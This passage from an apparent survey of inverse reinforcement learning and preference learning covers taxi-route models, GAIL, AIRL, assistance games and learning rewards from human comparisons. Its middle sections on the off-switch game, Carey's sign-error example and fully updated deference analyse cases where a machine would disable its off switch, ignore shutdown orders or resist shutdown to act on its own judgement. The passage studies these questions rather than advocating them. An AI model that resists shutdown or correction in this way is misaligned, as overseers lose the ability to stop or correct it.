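The companion paper added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment, and trained on 80 per cent of the trips. Ziebart and colleagues' model predicted 93.2 per cent of turns when the destination was known, compared with 86.2 per cent for the best of several models that counted what drivers had previously done at each junction. When a counting model divided the map into four million possible destination cells, its accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent, because the training data hardly ever contained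 the same junction and destination together. A reward per mile of road still applies to destinations the drivers never visited, which supports learning a reward instead of copying actions, at least within one city.

### How plain the observation was

The drivers went about their ordinary work without being asked to demonstrate good driving, which makes the taxi study a much better test of learning from observation than the 2000 and 2004 experiments with simulated experts. But the researchers supplied the map, the list of features and the assumption that every trip followed a reasonably efficient route to its destination. They had to guess where trips ended, since a cab may stop longer at a traffic light than to let out a passenger. They also surveyed the drivers about what influenced their routes, to help choose features for the companion paper.

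The model doesn't distinguish the drivers' mistakes from what they value either, because matching their feature totals reproduces their habits, as it did in Abbeel and Ng's method. If the drivers regularly take slow roads out of habit, fitting the model raises the reward for such roads, just as it would if they took them because they were quiet.

Averaging over drivers also hides how they differ, so a single collective cost function may predict a fleet quite well without describing any driver in it. The companion paper reports a survey in which 21 students chose among seven routes between two familiar places. No more than eight chose the same route under any conditions, and 15 changed their choice with the time of day or the weather.

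Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, applied the approach more broadly, to the daily activities of 12,248 people in an American time-use survey. Their model needed an average of 118.3 bits to encode a person's day, against 122.6 for a simple model in which each activity depends on the one before. They called these results preliminary, and such a small gain is weak evidence about whether the method can learn what people want from their lives.

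### When outcomes are uncertain

The outcome of taking a road is predictable, but many actions have uncertain outcomes. The 2008 paper handled these with an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its random events. This can make a gamble look better than a safe action with a higher expected reward. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 for certain, and another brings 2 or −2 with equal probability. The approximation gives the safe action a weight of exp(1), about 2.7, and the gamble the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), about 3.8, so it predicts that the agent gambles 58 per cent of the time.

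In their follow-up, Ziebart and colleagues replaced this with an exact treatment that averages over outcomes inside the exponential. The gamble then counts as its average reward of 0, and the agent takes it 27 per cent of the time. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey developed the idea in 2010 as maximum causal entropy, in which the randomness of each choice depends only on what the agent knows when it chooses. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state its objective in terms of a cost c, which is a negative reward:

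maximise over c: min over policies π of ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_expert[c]

H(π) is the expected total of −log π(a|s), with later steps counting for less. The method finds a cost under which the expert does well and other policies do badly, even after a bonus for randomness. A designer can reuse that cost to plan elsewhere, but it may include potential shaping, which can mislead a planner once the environment changes.

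### Neural networks replace the feature list

These methods relied on people to choose the features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a neural network compute the reward r from what it receives about each state. The 2008 gradient needs only one more factor:

(expert's visits − model's expected visits) × ∂r/∂θ

The first factor shows which states need a higher or lower reward, and backpropagation, the usual way of training a network, supplies the second.

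In one of the grid worlds, every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and otherwise zero. A weighted sum of the nine colours can't express this, because the reward has to rise at four, fall at five and rise again at six. The network learned the reward accurately from demonstrations in which 30 per cent of actions were random, and the learned reward also worked when reused on new random maps. But these were small toy worlds whose transition probabilities the learner knew, and each round of training still required solving a planning problem.

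A real robot has no such table of probabilities. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimated Z from M paths that the robot actually tried:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)

Here c(τ) is the cost of path τ, and q(τ) is the probability that the robot's controller produces it. Dividing by q corrects for the controller trying some paths more often than others. The cost and the controller improve together, so the robot increasingly tries paths that matter for the estimate.

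Finn and colleagues moved a robot's arm by hand to give it 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks, placing a plate in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup. Their hand-written cost for the first task had led the robot to crack a plate. The controller trained alongside the learned cost placed the plate every time, and so did a new controller trained afterwards on that cost. In the pouring task, the controller trained alongside the cost succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time at new cup positions, but one trained afterwards succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. Finn and colleagues concluded that for hard tasks one could keep the controller and discard the cost.

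Ho and Ermon questioned the need to learn a cost when the aim is to imitate. They proved that, with no restriction on the cost, maximum causal entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does, so a learner can aim for that match directly. In their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's, while the learner changes its policy to make this harder.

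Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with trained programs as the experts. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while direct copying never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Direct copying needed less data on one simple reaching task. Versions of Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant", which shows how much they depend on well-chosen features. But GAIL leaves no reward to reuse, because when the learner matches the expert perfectly, the classifier gives 0.5 for every action and so no longer distinguishes between them.

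### Taking the shaping out

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to combine GAIL's training with a reward that would transfer. They first showed how an accurate imitator's reward can fail. In the two-state world, where B has a reward of 1 and A has 0, suppose the learned reward measures how much worse each action is than the expert's. Moving from A and staying in B then earn 0, while staying in A and moving from B earn −0.9. This reward works perfectly until a fault swaps the two controls. Because it reflects the expert's habits as well as her goal, an agent in A that uses the "move" control now stays there for ever, collecting 0 each time and never reaching B.

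Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), gives the classifier a fixed form, where π is the learner's policy:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term in h has the form of potential shaping, so it can absorb shaping during training. Afterwards the designer discards h and keeps g, which depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

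Ng and Russell also restricted rewards to states, but the rewards (0, 1) and (−100, 3) both fitted their perfect expert's behavior. Fu and colleagues can distinguish such rewards because, like Cao and colleagues, they assume that the expert makes mistakes in a known pattern, which reveals how strong her preferences are.

In one transfer test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from the ant running, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. An ant retrained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and scored 130.3, while GAIL's old policy scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so much of the performance was lost in transfer. Restricting the reward to states also lowered AIRL's score on a simulated running cheetah whose body stayed the same, from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

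The experts in these tests were programs trained on a known reward, so the results concern transfer and give no evidence about learning by observing people. The taxi drivers' penalty for left turns would also have broken the state-only rule, because it depends on where the driver goes next. A reward for road segments alone could not express it unless each state also recorded the turn that led there.

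## Inverse reinforcement learning as a plan for safe AI, 2015 to 2019

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley developed a plan for safe AI in which the person and the machine work together on the same problem. The taxi drivers and simulated experts in earlier studies had no reason to help the program that learned from them. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell reduced the plan to three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

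An ordinary reinforcement learner takes its reward as given, so a person who tries to stop it is an obstacle to earning that reward. If the machine is instead uncertain about what people want, it can treat the person's attempt as evidence that it is doing something wrong.

### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised the plan. It identified two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward and adopt it as its own. The first is that a robot that watched someone make their morning coffee would learn to seek coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the human's reward solves this. The second is that a person who makes coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot teaches it poorly. It would be better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and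 let it try, even if its first attempts go badly.

Cooperative IRL (CIRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state s and choose an action, and the next state depends on both actions. Both players then receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and learns more from what she does. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn whenever doing so raises their total reward, so neither needs a separate instruction.

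Researchers also call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits the idea to Alan Fern and colleagues, who had modelled a digital assistant that infers its user's goal. Their model treats the user as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the user a player in the game, which gives her a reason to teach the assistant her goal.

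Cooperative games with hidden information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In CIRL, the only hidden information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can therefore replace the two players with a single planner, and that the robot's best action depends only on the current state and its current beliefs about θ. But the proof assumes that both players can agree on a joint strategy in advance, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow one.

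### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Suppose a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The true value is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

An expert acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes the expert acts this way infers only that θ is below 0.5. The remaining values average 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

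Making one of each is the better lesson whenever

1 + 50 ≥ (2 + 90)(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92

By symmetry, making one of each stays the better lesson up to θ = 51/92. The person should therefore do so for any θ between about 0.446 and 0.554, while an expert working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect on a grid, where the robot watched a demonstration and then had to act from a random position. The expert demonstration went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where the peak was. An instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward. In tests with 500 random sets of reward weights, the instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. A program generated both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment is evidence that teaching helps this learner, but not that people would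 teach it this way.

This departs from the hope that a robot could learn simply by observing people, because the person gets the best results by changing her behavior to help the robot. The robot can also make a new kind of mistake, because it has to guess whether she is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two ways it can guess wrong. A literal robot takes actions at face value, while a pedagogic one assumes that the human chose them to teach. In any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a human who teaches does better than a pedagogic robot with a human who doesn't, so a designer who has to risk one of these mistakes should prefer the literal robot.

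### The off switch

In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Russell illustrated the argument with a robot that has to stay on to fetch the coffee.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the human, U. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

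Suppose U is 2 or −1 with equal probability, and the human knows which.

| The robot's choice | If U = 2 | If U = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and the human never errs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait, and she errs one time in five | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Wait, and she errs half the time | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

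0.5 × 2(1 − e) − 0.5 × e = 1 − 1.5e

This exceeds 0.5 only if e is below one third. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by ignoring the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about U. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because it learns about what the human wants without losing anything, as when asking the driver about collisions before changing lanes.

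A robot that is certain of U has no such reason. If it is sure that U is 0.5, waiting for a human who errs one time in ten is worth only 0.45, so it acts at once. The uncertain robot in the table also expects 0.5 from acting, but waiting for the same human is worth 0.85 to it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a human who first signals her preferences to the robot. When her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

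For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[slope of π_H] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot)

Here π_H is the probability that the human allows the action, and its slope measures how strongly that probability rises with U. The first term is the benefit of a human whose choices reflect what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

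A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because in the calculations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### A sign error

These results assume that the robot has the right beliefs about what it doesn't know. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the robot's programmers make a mistake. In its example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. θ is either 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows which, while the robot considers both equally likely. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot calculates the value of the risky option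 as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommended, but certain about the sign. It takes the risky option whatever its estimate of θ, and nothing the human does can change that, even telling it to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which loses 50. These cases lower the expected value by 2.5, and the game never yields more than 2, so no human strategy has a positive expected value.

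Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order works better. The human can ask for the safe option and then order a shutdown if the machine does something else. This yields 1 from a correct machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the situations where the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct machine shut down. If the reward exactly compensates the machine for being off, the result depends on whether the machine gains or loses slightly by avoiding the button.

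Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a check for such errors in 2017. Their robot obeys the human for a fixed number of steps, then acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the human's orders accurately. Carey replied that a machine might fail to distinguish a good action from a bad one. Its predictions would still be correct every time, so it would pass the check and then take the bad action indefinitely.

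Carey chose the size of the loss and the rate of faults, so his example does not show how often such failures would happen. But the example is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because people need a shutdown button most when the rest of the system is wrong. Carey recommended a small, separately verified module that can shut the machine down even if its reward or prior contains errors, and he thought CIRL could include one.

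### When the machine has learned enough

A machine that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned what it needs. This problem does not appear in the off-switch game because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide. In the earlier example, waiting for a human who errs one time in ten is worth 0.85, while a robot that could disable the switch and find out U for itself would get 1.

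*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, generalises this worry. A sufficiently capable machine could avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence it can about what people want, and then act on the result. If it foresees that it will eventually do better this way, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

This is harmless if the evidence leads the machine to the right values, but dangerous if its prior leads it to the wrong ones however much it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is going to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to listen to people about the colour, but not about whether to make paperclips.

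Preventing the machine from ever resolving its uncertainty about its goal would remove its reason to defer to people, because their behaviour would then give it no information about that goal. It would maximise the average of the goals it has not ruled out, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies.

*Updated deference is not a strong argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends uncertainty against this objection, but allows that the approach may have other insurmountable problems. A comment on the post traces the dispute to the fact that uncertainty alone doesn't make a machine accept correction once it has seen all the evidence. Designers therefore still need a learning procedure that gets the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to write, and had hoped that deference would make it unnecessary.

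The switch is also worth keeping even if the machine has learned people's preferences perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the human may know a fact about the world that the machine lacks, and so may see that its plan would be disastrous. But this does not protect against a machine that has learned the wrong preferences. Whether it learns the wrong ones depends on how it interprets human mistakes.

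### Doughnuts and false beliefs

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so a learner that uses it would take a person's daily smoking as strong evidence that she wants to smoke, even if she wishes to quit. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to avoid this error by modelling false beliefs and inconsistency over time as systematic failures.

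They represented inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. If both payments are 30 days further off, they count as $3.23 and $3.44, so she prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

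Evans and colleagues distinguished people who foresee temptation from people who don't. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop. She hasn't foreseen the temptation and ends up in the shop. Beth has similar preferences but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Their program uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise. From Alice's route, it infers that she either chooses very erratically or failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. If a noodle shop near the café is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's route is that she was heading there, thinking it was open.

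In one test, someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, while a version without inconsistent discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same choices to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split.

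A separate test with 120 people gave clearer support. These participants had already seen the person go to the café twice, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's and Beth's routes. Other people, who saw a route without this background, more often mentioned preferences or false beliefs. These tests measure how well the program agrees with human judges, who may be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority for future work.

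A known bias can even help the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with a different reward in each of two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth to her, so the learner can't infer their values from her choice. An over-optimistic person risks falling in to reach the reward she values more, so the learner can infer which one she prefers, but only if it knows that she is over-optimistic.

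### What counts as a mistake

Evans and colleagues specified two biases by hand, but people have many more. In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" (2015), Christiano argued that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagined having a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and thought that using it to find any reasonable approximation of what she wants was still a wide-open problem.

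Christiano pointed out that even a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour leads only to imitation, so the usual approach of making a model more accurate is not enough. To do better than a person, a machine needs a model of that person's errors, which he called "the main affair", to identify which behaviour to discard. He also doubted that asking what the brain is optimising would give a useful answer, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

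Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned a similar worry into a formal argument. They described a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward and the planner p is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all her biases. The argument runs as follows:

1. An observer sees only the person's policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it.
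2. Any reward fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
3. Suppose the observer prefers the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Every pair that fits is enough to reproduce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
4. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as π. In one, the person wants nothing and follows π anyway. In another, she is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to take exactly the actions that π prescribes. In a third, she hates those actions and always does what she hates most.
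5. A reasonable pair is more complicated than π, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.
6. An observer who prefers simplicity will therefore choose an absurd pair over a reasonable one.

One can also reverse the signs of both the reward and the planner in any pair. A driver who wants to crash, but always chooses the worst way to bring a crash about, stays behind the truck just as a careful driver does. Describing her takes hardly any more code, so an observer who favors simple explanations still cannot tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. Watching her on other roads does not help, because she behaves like the careful driver on all of them. In Cao and colleagues' result, by contrast, a second environment can reveal the reward because the observer already knows how the agent plans.

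Armstrong and Mindermann proved steps 2 and 4 for any reasonable programming language. The condition is needed because in a contrived language the correct pair could be a single symbol. They supported step 5, a conjecture, with examples. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number changes what people will pay for something. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the pair contains judgements that are not in the behaviour. This makes step 5 plausible, but the point about reversed signs does not depend on it.

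### Adding assumptions about people

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann called these *normative assumptions* and recommended using them to get around the problem their argument raised. They hoped that a few, with enough data, would be sufficient. Even the assumption that people are roughly rational rules out the driver who wants to crash.

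Looking at how someone reaches a decision could also help show what they want. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand and calls his bet. If she is judging by her cards, she expects to win, so her call suggests she wants money. If she is judging by Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose, so she may want to flatter him by letting him win. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer who could see the calculation behind it could tell which explanation is right. To do this with a human brain, the observer would first need to know which processes represent the cards and which represent Bob.

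Another option is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to model how simulated people with known biases plan. The method still required assumptions. One version learned the planner from tasks where the reward was known, while the other started close to rational planning and adjusted to fit the behaviour. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing exact planning with a neural network reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

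Later theory has made the problem look harder. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out which errors in the assumed model of behaviour an IRL method can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this to mistakes about the discount factor and how the environment works, and finds IRL highly sensitive to many plausible errors. It concludes that guaranteeing reliable inference in real situations may be prohibitively difficult.

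Human error also weakens the case for deference. Armstrong and Mindermann warned that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. It might also change her behaviour and then infer the wrong preferences from it, as when a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and infers from her purchase that she likes the product. They suggested defining manipulation as putting a person in a situation where she acts badly according to her own reward function. But applying this definition requires already knowing that reward function.

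### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. Christiano distinguished ambitious value learning, which tries to learn what people ultimately want, from narrow value learning, which tries to learn their immediate goals, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. In 2018, Rohin Shah made the distinction central to the Alignment Forum sequence *Value Learning*, where he republished Christiano's post as an analysis of the ambitious version.

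People often behave almost rationally in a narrow task, so a simple model of their mistakes may be good enough. Christiano thought that IRL could work for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The narrow approach still assumes that the person is roughly rational, so it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. But that assumption is much safer when the task is parking a car than when it is planning a life.

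*AssistanceZero* applies assistance games to a much larger problem than the grids of 2016. An assistant helps a person construct a building in a Minecraft-like world without being told which of about 10^400 possible buildings the person wants. The method builds on AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself, and adds a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the reward. The trained assistant outperformed imitation learning and ordinary reinforcement learning, and people needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help.

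This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while still uncertain about a complicated goal. But every goal is a building, and the designers supplied both the distribution of goals and the means of modelling the person. The assistant therefore has to find out which building she wants, but not whether something else would be better for her.

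## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017: comparisons replace demonstrations

A person can demonstrate a task only if they can do it, as the taxi drivers and the helicopter pilot could. Few people could make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip by controlling each of its joints, but almost anyone can see whether it has done one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a learning method on this difference. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. The AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind ran the project together. Two years earlier, Christiano had argued that inferring what people want from what they do would be hard even with unlimited data. Comparisons let the researchers ask people directly instead.

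Learning from demonstrations also worked poorly on some tasks that people can do. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that leading IRL methods failed on Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning.

### Ratings and comparisons before 2017

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for estimating scores from judgements about pairs. The Elo system in chess works on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one will beat the other. Christiano and colleagues likewise used the difference between two clips' total rewards to estimate the chance that a person would prefer one to the other.

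In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) used ratings of single actions instead. A trainer watched a program play Tetris and could send a positive or negative signal after each move. The program learned to predict these signals and always chose the move with the highest predicted signal. It did not add up later rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who praises a move has already considered where it leads.

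By its third game, the program was clearing an average of 65.89 lines. No other program in the comparison had cleared more than 5 by then, but one, a genetic algorithm, reached 586,103 after 3,000 games. With human signals, the program learned much faster but its final level of play was far lower.

Knox and Stone argued that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one. They also noted that ratings shift because trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so a move praised in the first game may earn no praise in the third. Comparisons avoid some of this problem because the judge needs no fixed standard, and Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

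Two groups had already combined comparisons with reinforcement learning. From 2011 onwards, Riad Akrour and colleagues used preferences between whole trajectories, and in 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used preferences between short ones. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's group worked on small problems where the reward could be a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson's group assumed that the reward measures how close behaviour comes to an unknown target policy, and tested the idea with preferences generated by their own model instead of by people.

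Christiano and colleagues replaced the feature list with a neural network. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because a clip of one or two seconds is quick to judge.

### The training loop

The program starts with a random policy and an untrained reward network, and improves both together:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the network predicts.
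2. The program cuts clips from this behaviour and shows a person two at a time.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two are impossible to compare. The program discards pairs of the last kind.
4. The program adjusts the reward network to fit the answers collected so far, and the policy goes on training with the updated reward.

These processes run at the same time. The program requests many comparisons at the beginning, when the policy is still random, and fewer as training continues. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy.

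### From all routes to two clips

The formula that connects rewards to answers is a special case of the exponential path model of 2008, in which the probability of a route is the exponential of its total reward divided by a sum Z over all possible routes. If a person chooses between only two clips, with total rewards R₁ and R₂, then Z has two terms:

P(clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives

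P(clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in total reward. If the totals are equal, the person picks each clip half the time. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent.

Adding the same constant c to both totals changes nothing, because exp(c) cancels:

exp(R₁ + c) / (exp(R₁ + c) + exp(R₂ + c)) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

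Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether a constant should be added to the reward at every step. The constant is harmless if all episodes last equally long. If the agent can end an episode early, a positive constant gives it a reason to prolong the episode, and a negative one gives it a reason to finish quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals part of the goal, but this also made the constant harmless.

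Because Z has only two terms, the program can calculate the probability of an answer directly. Earlier exponential models needed sweeps through a road network or sampled paths.

The program fits the network by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over all answers of −log(the probability that the network gave to that answer). Suppose the network gives the two clips totals of 2 and 1, which means a probability of 0.73 that the person picks the first. The loss is 0.31 if she picks the first and 1.31 if she picks the second. If she picks the second, the next adjustment lowers the first total and raises the second in proportion to 0.73, the probability the network gave to the first clip. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip and pulls the prediction towards 50 per cent.

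### Careless answers and disagreeing networks

A tired judge can press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious, but the logistic formula implies that people almost never choose a much worse clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05.

If one clip is better by 10, the plain formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.00005, so a single mistake adds 10 to the loss and can distort the reward. With the adjustment, the probability is 5 per cent and the mistake adds only 3. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, later found that between 5 and 10 per cent of their judges' answers were wrong, so the assumed 5 per cent was reasonable, if slightly low. The adjustment covers only random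 mistakes, so if judges consistently prefer the wrong thing, the network will learn to reward it.

To track uncertainty, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks, usually three. Each learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then rescaled the networks' rewards and trained the policy on the average.

"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" also used the networks to choose which clips the person compared. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, used each network to predict her choice, and showed her the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. If the three networks give the first clip probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, her choice will be evidence against at least one of them. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, and she may have no preference.

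Lopes and colleagues had chosen questions in a similar way, with more encouraging results. Christiano and colleagues called their rule for choosing pairs a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than random choice. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the extra networks because these slowed training without improving on random choice.

### Robots, games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used to score its performance. Most of the judges were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. Each experiment with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. In parallel experiments, a program replaced the judges and always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

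| Task | Human comparisons | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Mostly contractors | Usually slightly less effective than the program's answers |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Similar to or slightly worse than the program's answers on most games |
| Robot backflip | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Simulated cheetah on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Moved forward on one leg |
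| Keeping level with cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | The researchers | Stayed level for much of the time |

On the robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the program, the learner did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to success.

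Human judges sometimes helped in the same way. They preferred clips in which the four-legged ant stood upright, as their instructions asked, and the ant learned better from them than from the program. In Enduro, they rewarded any progress towards passing another car. The standard algorithm, which learned from the game's own score, made little headway because it rarely passed a car by chance.

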